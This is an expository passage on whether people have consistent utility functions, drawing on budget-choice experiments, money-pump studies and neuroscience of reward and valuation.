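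Someone who makes every choice by tossing a coin also satisfies the triangle inequalities. The evidence therefore suggests that lasting cycles are rare, but a person can pass the test with a different ranking at every choice. The test checks whether people have a utility function at each moment, and provides little evidence about whether that function stays the same from one choice to the next.

### Choosing from a budget

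Economists often test whether one ranking fits all of a person's choices by asking the person to divide a budget. Each answer shows which option the person chose over everything else they could have afforded.

Suppose Tom has 100 cents to spend on tokens in two accounts, X and Y. A coin toss then determines which account pays out. In the first round, an X token costs 1 cent and a Y token costs 2 cents, and Tom buys 20 X and 40 Y. In the second round, the prices are swapped, and he buys 40 X and 20 Y.

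| | Cost of 20 X and 40 Y | Cost of 40 X and 20 Y |
|---|---|---|
| First round | 100 cents (bought) | 80 cents |
| Second round | 80 cents | 100 cents (bought) |

In the first round, Tom could have bought the other bundle and had 20 cents left for more tokens. If he prefers more tokens to fewer, his choice shows that he strictly prefers 20 X and 40 Y to that bundle. His choice in the second round implies the opposite preference. No single ranking that favors more tokens over fewer is consistent with both purchases.

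The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference rules out such contradictions, including those that run through a chain of purchases. If someone's choices reveal, directly or through a chain, that they like bundle A at least as much as bundle B, they must never buy B when A would cost less than their whole budget.

The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 (Afriat's theorem) that a finite set of choices from budgets satisfies this axiom if and only if some continuous utility function fits all of them. The function must give larger bundles higher numbers, which excludes the constant function, and within each budget it must have its maximum at the bundle the person bought.

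One half of the theorem is easy to see, because no utility function can represent a cycle. The other half is more surprising, because it yields a utility function from a short list of choices. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, sets out the construction. For each purchase *t*, at prices *p*ₜ, we look for a utility *u*ₜ of the bundle *x*ₜ and a positive number λₜ, the value of a little extra money at that point, such that for every other purchase *s*

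*u*ₛ − *u*ₜ ≤ λₜ (cost of *x*ₛ at prices *p*ₜ − cost of *x*ₜ at prices *p*ₜ).

In words, a bundle that would have been cheaper must be worse by at least the value of the money saved, and a more expensive one can be better by at most the value of the extra money. If the choices satisfy the axiom, there are numbers that meet all these conditions, and we can build a utility function from them. For Tom's purchases, the conditions are *u*₂ − *u*₁ ≤ −20λ₁ and *u*₁ − *u*₂ ≤ −20λ₂. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −20(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible because both λs are positive.

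Since one slip is enough to violate the axiom, researchers also measure how large the violations are. The usual measure is Afriat's efficiency index, the largest fraction by which we can multiply every budget before comparing bundles and find no contradictions. Tom's index is 0.80, because when each budget is cut to 80 cents, the bundle he turned down no longer costs less than the budget. This means that he may be wasting up to 20 per cent of his money through inconsistency. An index of 1 means that a person wastes none.

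In *Consistency and Heterogeneity of Individual Behavior under Uncertainty* (2007), Choi, Fisman and colleagues gave 93 students and staff at Berkeley 50 decisions like Tom's. The prices varied from round to round, and each person received real money for one randomly chosen round. For comparison, the researchers simulated 25,000 people who picked a random point on each budget line. Their index averaged 0.60. All of them violated the axiom, and only 12 scored above 0.90. All but nine of the 93 real people scored at least 0.80, and most scored close to 1.

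People who choose at random can look consistent in a short experiment, but 50 decisions rule this out almost completely. In a simulation with only ten decisions, 20 per cent of random choosers satisfied the axiom perfectly and about half scored above 0.90.

A high score doesn't show why a person is consistent. *Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2013) points out that someone may handle a complicated task by following a simple rule, which makes their choices consistent but may not reflect what they want. Nora was consistent in this way when she chose her lunch alphabetically. In the study, 1,182 Dutch adults, a much more varied group than the one at Berkeley, each made 25 budget decisions. Their consistency varied widely, and younger, richer and better-educated people were more consistent on average.

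### Known and unknown odds

*Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) analysed a harder version of the task, in which 154 people each divided 50 budgets among three accounts. They knew that one account had a one-third chance of paying out, but not how the other two shared the remaining two thirds. Twenty people, or 13 per cent, satisfied the axiom perfectly. The median person fell short by 3.6 per cent of the budget, and one person in ten by more than 13 per cent. The results were very similar for 168 people who did the same task with known odds of one third for each account, with a median shortfall of about 3 per cent.

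With three accounts, people can violate the axiom through a longer cycle even if no two of their purchases contradict each other as Tom's do. Such cycles would be good evidence of cyclic preferences. However, all 134 people who violated the axiom had at least one pair of directly contradictory purchases, and only 25 also had a longer cycle without such a pair. Dembo and colleagues interpret the contradictory pairs as failures of completeness. But Tom might instead rank the two bundles and make a mistake, and his purchases alone don't show which explanation is correct.

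Satisfying the axiom requires only an ordinal utility function, but expected utility requires more. Tom's first purchase is odd even without the second, because the coin is fair and 40 X and 20 Y would have given him the same chances of the same prizes for 80 cents instead of 100. A single purchase cannot violate the revealed-preference axiom, but this one violates monotonicity, the condition that people prefer better chances of larger prizes.

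When Dembo and colleagues tested the choices of 154 people against expected utility, nobody's choices fitted it exactly, and 29 per cent of people had an efficiency index above 0.90. This is partly because many people dislike unknown odds, as Daniel Ellsberg had argued in 1961. Suppose someone puts more money on the known account than on one of the unknown accounts, even though the unknown one is cheaper. An expected-utility maximiser would do this only if they thought the unknown account had less than a one-third chance. If they do the same with the other unknown account when that one is cheaper, they must think its chance is also below one third. Both chances can't be below one third, because they have to add up to two thirds.

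These choices need not violate the revealed-preference axiom, so a person who dislikes unknown odds can have a utility function without maximising expected utility. Dembo and colleagues allowed for such attitudes but still required monotonicity, and found that 68 per cent of people scored above 0.90. For about half of the participants, allowing for these attitudes explained more of the departure from expected utility than remained as inconsistency or violations of monotonicity.

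When the odds are known, giving up expected utility does much less to explain people's choices. In *Ever since Allais* (2026), the same researchers report that for the vast majority of people, violations of independence were small compared with violations of transitivity, completeness or monotonicity. The gap between monotone preferences and expected utility was about a fifth as large as the gap between perfect consistency and monotone preferences. The Allais choices show that people can violate independence, but such violations account for little of their inconsistency in budget problems that resemble everyday choices.

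How many people count as consistent also depends on the task and on how strictly we judge consistency. In *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024), about 310 people made 75 choices from menus of lotteries. Fifty-three maximised expected utility throughout, compared with none in the budget experiment with unknown odds. Choosing one of a few lotteries leaves less room for small errors than placing a pointer on a budget line. Even so, when the researchers treated different answers to the same menu as a sign of indifference, only 28.5 per cent of people satisfied the weak axiom, which forbids direct contradictions between two choices.

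### How much is noise and how much is context

The budget experiments vary little except the prices, and people answer one kind of question at one screen for about an hour. In this setting, the typical person's choices deviate from a single ranking by no more than 3 or 4 per cent of their budget. Much of this inconsistency is probably noise, since direct contradictions are common and longer cycles without them are rare, but some of it is systematic. One of the Berkeley participants put everything into the cheaper account when the prices were far apart and split the tokens nearly equally when the prices were close. Expected utility is consistent with either habit alone but not with both together. A utility function that includes a special dislike of disappointment can accommodate both.

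Changes of wording, ownership, hunger or type of question have much larger effects. The sellers' median price for a mug was 2.3 times the choosers'. If the groups were alike, the wording of the disease problem changed the choices of at least half the people. Almost three quarters of Lichtenstein and Slovic's students reversed their ranking every time they had chosen the safer bet. We cannot convert these figures into percentages of a budget, so the comparison is rough. We also have no reason to think the four effects are typical, because the experimenters looked for situations in which people would be inconsistent. But each effect runs mainly in one direction, which random errors would not explain.

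A researcher can reduce noise by asking a person the same question many times and averaging the answers. This would give more precise prices for selling the mug and for choosing it, but it would not show which price reflects the mug's worth to that person.

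## Whether people are in fact exploited

Suppose someone prices a long shot at $6 and a safer bet at $4, but would rather play the safer bet. A trader could sell them the long shot for $6, swap it for the safer bet, buy that back for $4 and keep $2. Preference reversals of this kind are common in experiments, so traders should have many opportunities to exploit people this way.

### Trading against inconsistent people

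Lichtenstein and Slovic kept a transcript of an interview in which Lichtenstein talked a student through the trades. Bet A gave him an 11/36 chance of winning 1,600 points and a 25/36 chance of losing 150. Bet B gave him a 35/36 chance of winning 400 points and a 1/36 chance of losing 100. Both were worth about 385 points on average. He had chosen B over A three times, but had priced B at 400 points and A at 500 or more. In the imaginary trades he paid 550 points for A, swapped it for B, and sold B for 401, which left him 149 points down. He said he had noticed immediately, and asked how many times they were going to go through this.

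He noticed the loss but did not know what to change. To escape the pump while still choosing B, he would have had to price A below 400. He thought that would be "just to make myself look rational", because A was worth more to him than that. He also would not have been happier playing A than B, and he still preferred B when Lichtenstein gave up.

Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien (1985), in *Preference reversal and arbitrage*, and Chu and Chu (1990), in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, traded against people in experiments. Chu and Chu forced anyone whose choices and prices disagreed through a losing cycle of trades. According to Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, these people quickly learned to give answers that nobody could exploit, and applied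 the lesson to new pairs of bets. Because the trades were compulsory, they could stop their losses only by changing their answers, whereas Lichtenstein's student could have walked away with his preferences intact.

People also apply the lesson to questions where they can't lose money. Loomes and colleagues report that in *Rationality spillovers* (Cherry, Crocker and Shogren, 2001), it carried over to hypothetical gambles on experiences such as seeing a grizzly bear. People mostly adjusted by lowering their prices for long shots. In a later experiment, just explaining money pumps with made-up examples had similar effects.

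A forced cycle costs a person the difference between their two prices each time round. Without a trader, the losses in these experiments are tiny. *Preference Reversal* (Braga, 2003) discusses the economist Glenn Harrison's estimate that inconsistency cost subjects about 0.6 cents per decision. Each decision had a 1-in-18 chance of counting, so the cost was about 12 cents for each one that counted, on bets worth roughly $1.70 to $3.90. If Harrison is right, people may not have bothered to be consistent. Braga objects that the estimate is probably too low, because Harrison could not observe what the long shot was worth to anyone and seems to have assumed that it was worth as much as the person's price for the safer bet. If it was worth less, the true loss could easily be four times as large.

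### What an exploiter could earn at the supermarket

We can calculate what an exploiter could have earned from someone's ordinary shopping. Echenique, Lee and Shum propose an index based on this idea in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*. Suppose apples cost $2 and pears $1 on Monday, and the prices are reversed on Tuesday. Someone buys two apples on Monday and two pears on Tuesday.

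| | Cost of two apples | Cost of two pears |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | $4 (bought) | $2 |
| Tuesday | $2 | $4 (bought) |

An exploiter who starts with two apples sells them to this shopper on Monday for $4 and buys two pears for $2. On Tuesday the exploiter sells the pears to the shopper for $4 and buys two apples for $2. The exploiter now has two apples again and $4 more. The money-pump index is that $4 divided by the $8 the shopper spent, or 50 per cent.

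The shopper would have paid a shop the same $8, so they have not lost $4 in the way the dean's job candidate lost $3. They missed the chance to get the same fruit for $4 by buying the pears on Monday and the apples on Tuesday. Echenique and colleagues call their exploiter "a fictional character".

Their index can differ from Afriat's efficiency index, which depends on the choice in a contradiction that wastes the smallest share of spending. If two apples had cost $3.90 on Tuesday instead of $2, Afriat's index would be 0.975, a waste of only 2.5 per cent. The exploiter could still make $2 on Monday and 10 cents on Tuesday, together 26 per cent of the shopper's spending.

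Echenique and colleagues applied the index to two years of food purchases by 494 households in an American city, grouped into four-week periods, and found that 396 households violated the revealed-preference axiom at least once. A typical violation would have let an exploiter extract about 6 per cent of the spending involved, or $12.80 a month for a household with the average monthly food bill of $213. Violations were also rare, with a median of two contradictory pairs of periods out of a possible 325. An exploiter who knew everything in advance might therefore have made about $50 from a typical household over the two years, out of more than $5,000 spent on food.

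Even these violations may not be real. Echenique and colleagues used shelf prices, but shoppers paid a different price in about one purchase in seven, mainly because of coupons. They found that price errors of this size could explain all of the violations, although their test is lenient by design.

However, a low index is weak evidence that a household has stable wants. When Echenique and colleagues simulated households that divided the same budgets among foods at random, only three or four of the 494 violated the axiom, fewer than among the real households.

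### What the money measures

Lanier, Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality*, a paper they revised in 2026, prove a result that connects the pump to utility functions. They let the exploiter reshuffle a person's purchases among the days in whatever way earns the most. If the person bought bundle *x*ₜ at prices *p*ₜ on day *t*, and the exploiter buys the bundle from day σ(*t*) instead, the total money pump is

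the maximum, over all reshuffles σ, of the sum over days of *p*ₜ · (*x*ₜ − *x*_σ(*t*)).

According to the theorem, this amount is the least the person can have overpaid, whatever utility function we attribute to them, as long as the function treats all days alike and we add its values across days.

For the fruit, that amount is $4. Whatever utility function we choose, the shopper overpaid by at least $4, because they could have bought the same two bundles, and so had the same total utility, for $4 less. If their utility is the number of pieces of fruit, they overpaid by exactly $4, because every piece cost at least $1 on both days, so four pieces could not have cost less than $4.

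The general proof is similar. Lanier and colleagues show that the exploiter's purchases under the most profitable reshuffle are always consistent, so some utility function fits them. Judged by that function, the person wasted exactly what the exploiter gained.

The total money pump is therefore a distance, in dollars, between a person's purchases and the nearest utility function of a special kind. A person can be some distance from that kind and still have an ordinary utility function. Suppose a family buys one pudding and one box of crackers in November at $1 each, and two of each at Christmas at $2 each. An exploiter who bought the Christmas supplies in November could make $2. But an ordinary utility function can fit both purchases, such as one that favours larger amounts and an even balance between puddings and crackers. The family bought equal amounts both times, and it could not have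 bought the larger bundle with what it spent in November.

To deal with such cases, Lanier and colleagues also consider an exploiter who must never lose money on any day. This exploiter can't exploit the family, because he would lose $2 on the day he bought the larger bundle in November. The restricted pump is zero exactly when the purchases satisfy the revealed-preference axiom, that is, when an ordinary utility function fits them. It is still $4 for the fruit purchases.

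If only a small amount of money could be pumped from someone, a utility function describes their spending nearly perfectly in money terms. It may still miss much about how they choose, because the amount depends on how much prices change. If apples and pears had cost almost the same on both days, the shopper could have switched between them on every visit and wasted almost no money.

### Why people are rarely pumped

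Most people would notice a money pump at least as quickly as Lichtenstein's student did. *Humans don't generally have utility functions* points out that people don't get stuck in their cycles. They dislike going in circles and will settle a circular comparison by some arbitrary association. People also get tired. In a LessWrong discussion of whether human choice has to be transitive, one commenter expects to give up after a few steps, before anyone can take much advantage. The commenter thinks vague preferences also protect people, which makes sense because a trader can't plan a series of offers without knowing what the victim will accept.

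Loomes and colleagues associate obvious money pumps with confidence tricks, and suggest that simple rules protect people from them more than consistent preferences do. Someone who never responds to offers made on the doorstep or by e-mail can't be exploited through such offers, even if their preferences are inconsistent.

Competition protects people who don't follow such rules. The dean could charge $1 for each exchange because nobody else was offering contracts. If exchanging contracts cost nothing and several deans competed for the candidate's business, they would undercut one another until the exchanges were free, and the candidate could go round the cycle without losing anything. Laibson and Yariv (2007), in *Safety in Markets*, prove more generally that in a competitive market, people whose preferences are inconsistent over time never take part in a series of trades that leaves them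 with strictly less than they started with, even if they are wrong about how they will behave later. So the fact that people aren't money-pumped is no evidence that their preferences are consistent.

The protection is weaker when trading itself is costly. In an earlier version of the paper, Yariv and Laibson (2004) found that people could then plausibly make a series of trades that loses them money, but only if they misjudge their own future behaviour. For example, someone might buy a piano every January, expecting to practise, and sell it every June. The dealers may compete fiercely and make no unusual profit, but the buyer still pays for two deliveries a year, which someone who foresaw the sale would avoid by not buying the piano.

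### Consistent underneath, or just careful

People who stop losing money once they see the loss may have had consistent preferences all along and expressed them badly. Alternatively, their preferences may be inconsistent, and their caution may limit their losses.

Some experiments support the first view. Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz, in *Preference Reversals*, reanalysed earlier data and concluded that when payments reward truthful answers, a model with stable preferences and random errors fits as well as any model could. Kim and Hoffman (2015), in *The Role of Pre-play Learning in Understanding and Eliminating the Preference Reversal*, found that reversals disappeared when people watched the lotteries being played before answering. If a little experience is enough to eliminate the reversals, they look like misunderstandings of the odds.

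The forced trades are harder to interpret because anyone would learn from them to give consistent answers, even someone with no consistent preferences. Loomes and colleagues therefore studied repeated markets in which nobody used a money pump on the participants. The gap between buying and selling prices shrank with experience, but preference reversals did not become less common. One reason may be that only some mistakes lose people money in a market. Someone who values a mug at $3 but bids $5 learns nothing from the mistake if the price turns out to be $7, because they don't buy the mug.

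An experiment by Jack Knetsch, Fang-Fang Tang and Richard Thaler, described by Loomes and colleagues, suggests that different kinds of experience lead people to different prices, which shouldn't happen if experience revealed what they really wanted. Groups of ten people took part in repeated auctions for coffee mugs. In one kind of auction, the second-best offer set the price, so buyers saw prices above the typical bid and sellers saw prices below the typical asking price. Over time, buyers offered more and sellers asked for less. In the other kind, the ninth-best offer set the price, and buyers came to offer less while sellers asked for more. The usual gap between buyers and sellers therefore narrowed in the first kind of auction and widened in the second, although the mugs were the same. Kim and Hoffman also report a 2009 experiment by Braga and others in which feedback removed one kind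 of reversal and created another.

These results favour the second view, at least for the prices people put on things. Participants seem to have moved towards whatever prices they had seen, even though those prices contained no information about how much they would enjoy a mug. People who watch lotteries do learn about the odds, so the first view may well be right in that case.

### Slow pumps

A money pump would be harder to notice if it took years or drained something other than money. The forum question *Real-world examples of money-pumping?* raises the possibility that real exploiters take labour, time, attention or affection. It also suggests other explanations for the shortage of examples, such as gains too small to be worth the trouble.

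Gambling is a popular but disputed example of a real money pump. Casinos make a steady profit from people who would rather have more money than less, and Braga notes that Lichtenstein and Slovic also found preference reversals among gamblers betting their own money in Las Vegas. But losing money repeatedly is not the same as having cyclic preferences. The usual reply is that gamblers are buying excitement, just as cinemagoers buy entertainment.

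The reply is sometimes right, but it needs a limit, because we could say that any victim of a money pump enjoys it. One test is whether the gambler would switch to a cheaper source of the same excitement. Someone who is paying for an evening's fun should prefer a casino with better odds, other things being equal.

Excitement is a poor explanation for gamblers who want to stop and can't. Suppose someone pays on Sunday for software that blocks betting sites, then pays on Friday to get around it. By Friday night they have the access they started with and have paid twice. A love of betting would explain Friday's payment but not Sunday's. This person wants different things in different states, like the office workers who ordered different snacks before and after lunch. The cycle could therefore repeat every week even if the gambler's preferences were not cyclic at any one moment.

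## How the brain produces wants, and the proposal of a hidden utility function

A gambler who pays to block betting sites on Sunday and pays to get around the block on Friday may be acting on more than one set of values. Many neuroscientists think several processes in the brain assign value to the same action, and that the one that prevails can change from day to day. If one of these processes were consistent, people might have a utility function hidden by the effects of the others.

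### Learning what to want

People and other animals learn the value of most things from the rewards that follow them. Nobody is born wanting banknotes, for example. The neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz studied this learning in monkeys by occasionally playing a tone and then giving them a drop of water. At first, neurons that release dopamine fired in a burst when the water came. Over time they responded more to the tone and less to the water, and if the tone played but no water followed, they fired less than usual. Their activity matched the difference between the reward the monkey got and the reward it expected, which neuroscientists call the reward prediction error.

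A simple rule shows how such an error could teach an animal what something is worth:

new value = old value + η × (reward − old value).

The learning rate η is a number between 0 and 1. With a learning rate of 0.2 and a reward of 1 each time, the value rises from 0 to 0.2, then to 0.36 and 0.49, and approaches 1. The error shrinks at each step, so the animal learns nothing from a reward it fully expects.

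Brain scans show related signals in people. *Economic and social values in the brain* (Messimeris, Levy and Le Bouc, 2023) reviews evidence that activity rises with how pleasant people find money, snacks, wine or music in two regions: the ventral striatum, deep in the brain, and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the middle of the frontal lobes. When people choose, activity in the prefrontal region also reflects how long they would have to wait for each option, how much effort it would take and how uncertain it is.

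### Wanting and liking

Many neuroscientists once thought that dopamine produced pleasure. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes the experiments that changed their minds. Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, much as human babies do. Berridge and others destroyed 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine in the striatum of some rats. These rats never ate, drank or pursued any other reward of their own accord, but they still licked their lips normally when an experimenter put a sweet solution in their mouths. When researchers instead stimulated the dopamine system, rats pursued food more but showed no more pleasure in it.

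Berridge therefore distinguishes wanting, the pull of a reward or of something that signals it, from liking, the pleasure of getting it. People with Parkinson's disease, who are short of dopamine, give normal ratings to sugar and milkshakes even when they are too apathetic to seek them out. In another study, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of the drug or another for salt water. They said both were worthless and insisted they had sampled the two equally, but they had pressed the cocaine button more. A utility function based on their behaviour would rank the cocaine higher, but one based on their reports would rank the two equally.

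Edmund Rolls thinks wanting and liking are less separate than this suggests. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* sets out his theory that the same specification of a goal makes an animal both work for a reward and enjoy receiving it. He argues that this would be efficient because genes would need to specify each goal only once.

Even if Berridge is right that people can want things out of proportion to the pleasure they bring, that does not make their wants inconsistent, since utility does not measure pleasure. The problem is that wanting depends on cues, so it changes with context. *"Wanting" versus "needing" related value* reports that the sight of M&M's or cigarettes leads people to consume more even after they have had their fill.

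### Three ways to value a lever

The neuroscientist Peter Dayan distinguishes three systems that assign value to what an animal might do. The model-based system plans, using knowledge of what each action leads to and how good those outcomes would be now. The model-free system repeats what has been rewarded, storing a value for each action without recording what the reward was. The Pavlovian system produces reflexes, such as approaching signs of food and withdrawing from signs of danger, whether or not these reflexes help.

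A rat pressing a lever for cheese could be using either of the first two systems. Daw writes in *Model-based reinforcement learning as cognitive search* that the rat's behaviour is goal-directed only if it depends on knowing both that the lever produces cheese and that the cheese is worth having.

Suppose the rat can press the lever for cheese, worth 10 to it, or pull a chain for grain, worth 4. After many trials, both systems value the lever at 10 and the chain at 4. The rat then eats poisoned cheese in another cage and becomes ill, which lowers the value of cheese to −5.

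| | Lever (cheese) | Chain (grain) | Favoured action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both systems, before the illness | 10 | 4 | Lever |
| Model-based system, afterwards | −5 | 4 | Chain |
| Model-free system, afterwards | 10 | 4 | Lever |

The model-based system combines "lever leads to cheese" with "cheese is now bad" and immediately favours the chain. The model-free system still has a value of 10 stored for the lever, because the rat has not pressed it since the illness. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a reward of −5 for each further piece of cheese, the stored value would fall to 8.5, 7.15, 5.9, 4.8 and then 3.9. The rat would have to eat five more pieces before the model-free system favoured the chain too.

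In such experiments, moderately trained rats usually stop pressing the lever, while rats with much more training keep pressing it. Damage to one part of the striatum keeps rats responsive to the change however long they have trained, and damage to a neighbouring part makes even briefly trained rats act from habit. *Learning, Reward, and Decision Making*, by O'Doherty, Cockburn and Pauli, reviews evidence that the two systems are in at least partly distinct locations in the brain.

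*Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning* (Dayan and Berridge, 2014) explains why an animal might benefit from having both planning and stored values. Planning makes good use of limited experience, but searching through an action's possible consequences takes a huge amount of computation. Stored values take a lot of experience to learn but are available immediately. One proposal is that the brain relies on whichever system's estimates are less uncertain, so that planning guides unfamiliar tasks and habit takes over in familiar ones.

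Reflexes can work against both. *The misbehavior of value and the discipline of the will* (Dayan, Niv and colleagues, 2006) describes an experiment in which a key lit up shortly before food arrived. Pigeons pecked the key, although they would have got the food anyway. When experimenters withheld the food every time a pigeon pecked, the pigeons pecked less but didn't stop, and so lost food. In another experiment, chicks could get food only by running away from it, and they could not learn to do so.

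Dayan and colleagues model the pigeon with a weight ω for the reflex and 1 − ω for what the bird has learned. The balance in favour of not pecking is

(1 − ω) × (learned advantage of not pecking) − ω × (expected food).

The learned advantage is 1, because not pecking always brings one unit of food and pecking brings none. If ω is 2/3 and the pigeon gets food half the time, the balance is 1/3 − 1/3 = 0. The pigeon is then equally likely to peck or not, so it does get food half the time. In the other settings they illustrate, the pigeon refrains from pecking about 95 per cent of the time when ω is 0.2, and a little under 40 per cent when ω is 0.8.

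People show a similar conflict. *Go and no-go learning in reward and punishment* fits human choices with models in which Pavlovian responses compete with learned actions. Dayan and colleagues suggest that the same competition might explain why a dieter eats a cream bun. The bun would trigger an approach reflex, and the dieter would appear short-sighted because reflexes draw people towards nearby things. The usual explanation is that the dieter values immediate pleasures too highly compared with later ones.

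### The hidden utility function

Dayan points out that all three systems could share one utility function for outcomes and still favour different actions. In the cheese example, the stored value was correct when the rat learned it but had since gone out of date.

Building on this account, Muehlhauser proposed that if the habit and reflex systems cause people's inconsistent choices, the model-based system may contain something like a utility function. On reflection, people might also endorse the model-based system's values and dismiss habits and reflexes as crude shortcuts that evolution favoured because they needed little computation. Muehlhauser hoped his proposal would help with coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's idea that a powerful AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought further.

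Muehlhauser deliberately put "maybe" in the title of his post. He acknowledged that nobody knew how the three systems interact before a choice, how they combine to produce it, or whether the model-based system uses anything like a coherent utility function. He also quoted Yudkowsky's warning that keeping only the consistent part would be so convenient that one should expect someone to object, "Love and friendship were actually in the other two!"

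Suppose a man rings his sister every Sunday from habit and smiles by reflex whenever he sees her. If his model-based planning system also values her company, removing the habit and the reflex would leave his affection largely intact. But if that system values her only as a source of advice and lifts to the airport, removing them would leave a consistent but colder person, whose wants he might not recognise as his own. We could not tell which of these is true just from knowing that the model-based system is consistent.

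Readers of the post raised related doubts. One pointed out that natural selection has acted only on the combined behaviour of the systems, so the planning system's values might be wrong in ways that the other systems normally correct. Another worried that the proposal concerned wanting and ignored liking. If people get much of their enjoyment from doing things without planning, they might not much enjoy a world designed around their plans.

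The systems are also harder to separate than the proposal requires. Dayan and Berridge describe an experiment in which a lever appeared just before rats received a squirt of water three times as salty as the sea. The rats learned to avoid the lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall. The experimenters then gave them drugs that produced their first craving for salt. The next time the lever appeared, the rats ran to it and nibbled it, before they had tasted salt while craving it. Stored values could not explain this, because every experience of the salt had been bad. The reaction was Pavlovian, since pressing the lever had never produced anything, but it depended on knowing what the lever signalled.

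Dopamine signals can adjust just as quickly. Robke, Arbab and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release*, found that when rats had eaten their fill, a food cue immediately triggered less dopamine release, without any relearning. *Reward Bases* offers an explanation that does not require planning. The brain could store a separate value for each kind of reward and weight it by the animal's current need. If so, the systems that need little computation are less crude than Muehlhauser supposed.

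In people, the systems also alter one another. Doody, Van Swieten and Manohar (2022), in *Model-based learning retrospectively updates model-free values*, asked volunteers to rate a feature that had no bearing on their rewards. After each reward, the change in ratings depended on whether the person had taken the right action, which they could work out only from a model of the task. Planning had therefore influenced values that were supposed to be independent of it. Dolan and Dayan (2013), in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, describe goal-directed and habitual control as probably the two ends of a spectrum. If they are right, the instruction to "keep only the model-based part" is imprecise.

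The proposal plausibly explains the gambler and the dieter. It does much less to explain the Allais choices or the effect of wording in the disease problem, where people read about unfamiliar options and have no habit to fall back on. If any system can handle a described gamble with a 1 per cent chance of winning nothing, it should be the one that reasons about outcomes.

### Does the brain have a common scale?

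The hidden utility function can exist only if at least one system in the brain places very different outcomes on a single scale. Many neuroscientists think the brain does this routinely and call the scale a common currency.

Some of the best evidence comes from monkeys choosing between juices. If a monkey is indifferent between one drop of grape juice and three drops of apple juice, the experimenter values a drop of grape at three of apple, and looks for neurons whose firing matches that ratio. *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* summarises the results from the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes. Some cells there track the value of one of the juices on offer, others the value of the juice the monkey chooses, and others which juice it chooses. These are the inputs and outputs we would expect of a circuit that chooses by comparing values.

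Hayden and Niv, in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* (2021), argue that the brain may not use such a scale for most choices. By "value" they mean a single number for what an item is worth, comparable with the numbers for food, water or free time. People can often choose without one. A thirsty person may choose an orange over a car, and a person who has to get somewhere will choose the car, without working out what either is worth. Someone looking for a flat can compare flats on price, then size, then other features, instead of giving each an overall score. When experimenters let people uncover information piece by piece, they tend to compare all the options on one feature before moving to the next.

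An animal can also learn to choose well without learning values. Suppose four actions produce 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. A learner that becomes more likely to repeat an action whenever the result is better than expected may end up always taking the third. Its probabilities of taking the four actions would then be 0, 0, 1 and 0. It gets as much juice as possible, but those probabilities don't show that the second action is better than the first, or that the fourth is as good as the third.

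Hayden and Niv cite evidence that people sometimes learn this way. In a 2015 experiment by Palminteri and others, people learned which of two options was better in one pair that sometimes gave rewards and another that sometimes gave punishments. When they then had to choose between the worse option from the first pair and the better option from the second, they tended to choose the second, even though it had sometimes punished them and the other had sometimes rewarded them. That makes sense if they had learned to favour it over the option it was paired with, but not if they had learned what each option was worth.

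Recordings from neurons are ambiguous too. In one early study of the orbitofrontal cortex, neurons responded weakly to an option when the alternative was better and strongly to the same option when the alternative was worse. On a common scale, the option should have had the same value both times. One reply is that neurons can fire only so fast and may adjust their range to the available options. In some later recordings, responses to an option also varied less with the alternative. Hayden and Niv think a simpler explanation is that such neurons encode the result of a comparison. They propose a stricter test, in which two offers of 0.05 ml of juice, shown together for the first time, should produce the same response as one offer of 0.10 ml. As far as they knew, nobody had carried out this test.

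### What happens when experimenters interfere

Defenders of the common scale can reply that these neurons influence choices. Electrical stimulation of the orbitofrontal cortex can bias or disrupt monkeys' decisions, and *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* (Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa, 2022) argues that the region helps to compare the options. In *Neurons in the monkey orbitofrontal cortex mediate reward value computation and decision-making* (Setogawa, Mizuhiki and colleagues, 2019), monkeys saw two options one after the other. When the second appeared, many neurons responded to the difference in value between the two.

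The stimulation experiments are good evidence that these neurons contribute to the decision rather than only reflecting one made elsewhere. They are weaker evidence that the neurons encode values on a common scale, because stimulating neurons that encode only which of two options is better would also change an animal's choice.

Switching the region off has produced conflicting results. Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018), in *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, inactivated the middle part of rats' orbitofrontal cortex while they chose between goods and found no effect, as the group had previously found with the outer part. The method worked, since it disrupted a different task, in which each reward takes more work than the last. *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* notes that several other brain regions also carry value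 signals, and that interfering with those can change choices too. A common scale could therefore exist in a network that keeps working after losing any one part.

Evidence from human patients supports the same conclusion. Messimeris and colleagues report that damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex makes choices somewhat more variable, but the effects are small and patients can still decide readily. This suggests that the region steadies people's valuations but isn't the only part of the brain that makes them.

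### One value or several

If the brain used one scale for everything, different ways of measuring value should agree. Lopez-Persem, Rigoux and colleagues (2017), in *Choose, rate or squeeze*, tested this with 19 people, who considered offers that combined money for themselves with money for a charity. They chose between offers, rated how much they would like to receive them, and squeezed a handgrip to raise their chance of getting them. One formula fitted all three tasks best. If *G* is the person's gain and *D* the donation, the value of an offer is

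*V* = (α*G*^δ + (1 − α)*D*^δ)^(1/δ).

The selfishness parameter α was about the same in every task. Values calculated from the ratings or the squeezes predicted 77 to 78 per cent of people's choices, compared with 84 per cent for values calculated from the choices themselves. This is good evidence that the three tasks draw on much the same values.

However, δ, which determines how much weight the larger of the two amounts gets, differed between tasks. We can use the averages for each task to calculate the values of an even offer of 25 to each side and a selfish offer of 40 to the person and nothing to the charity.

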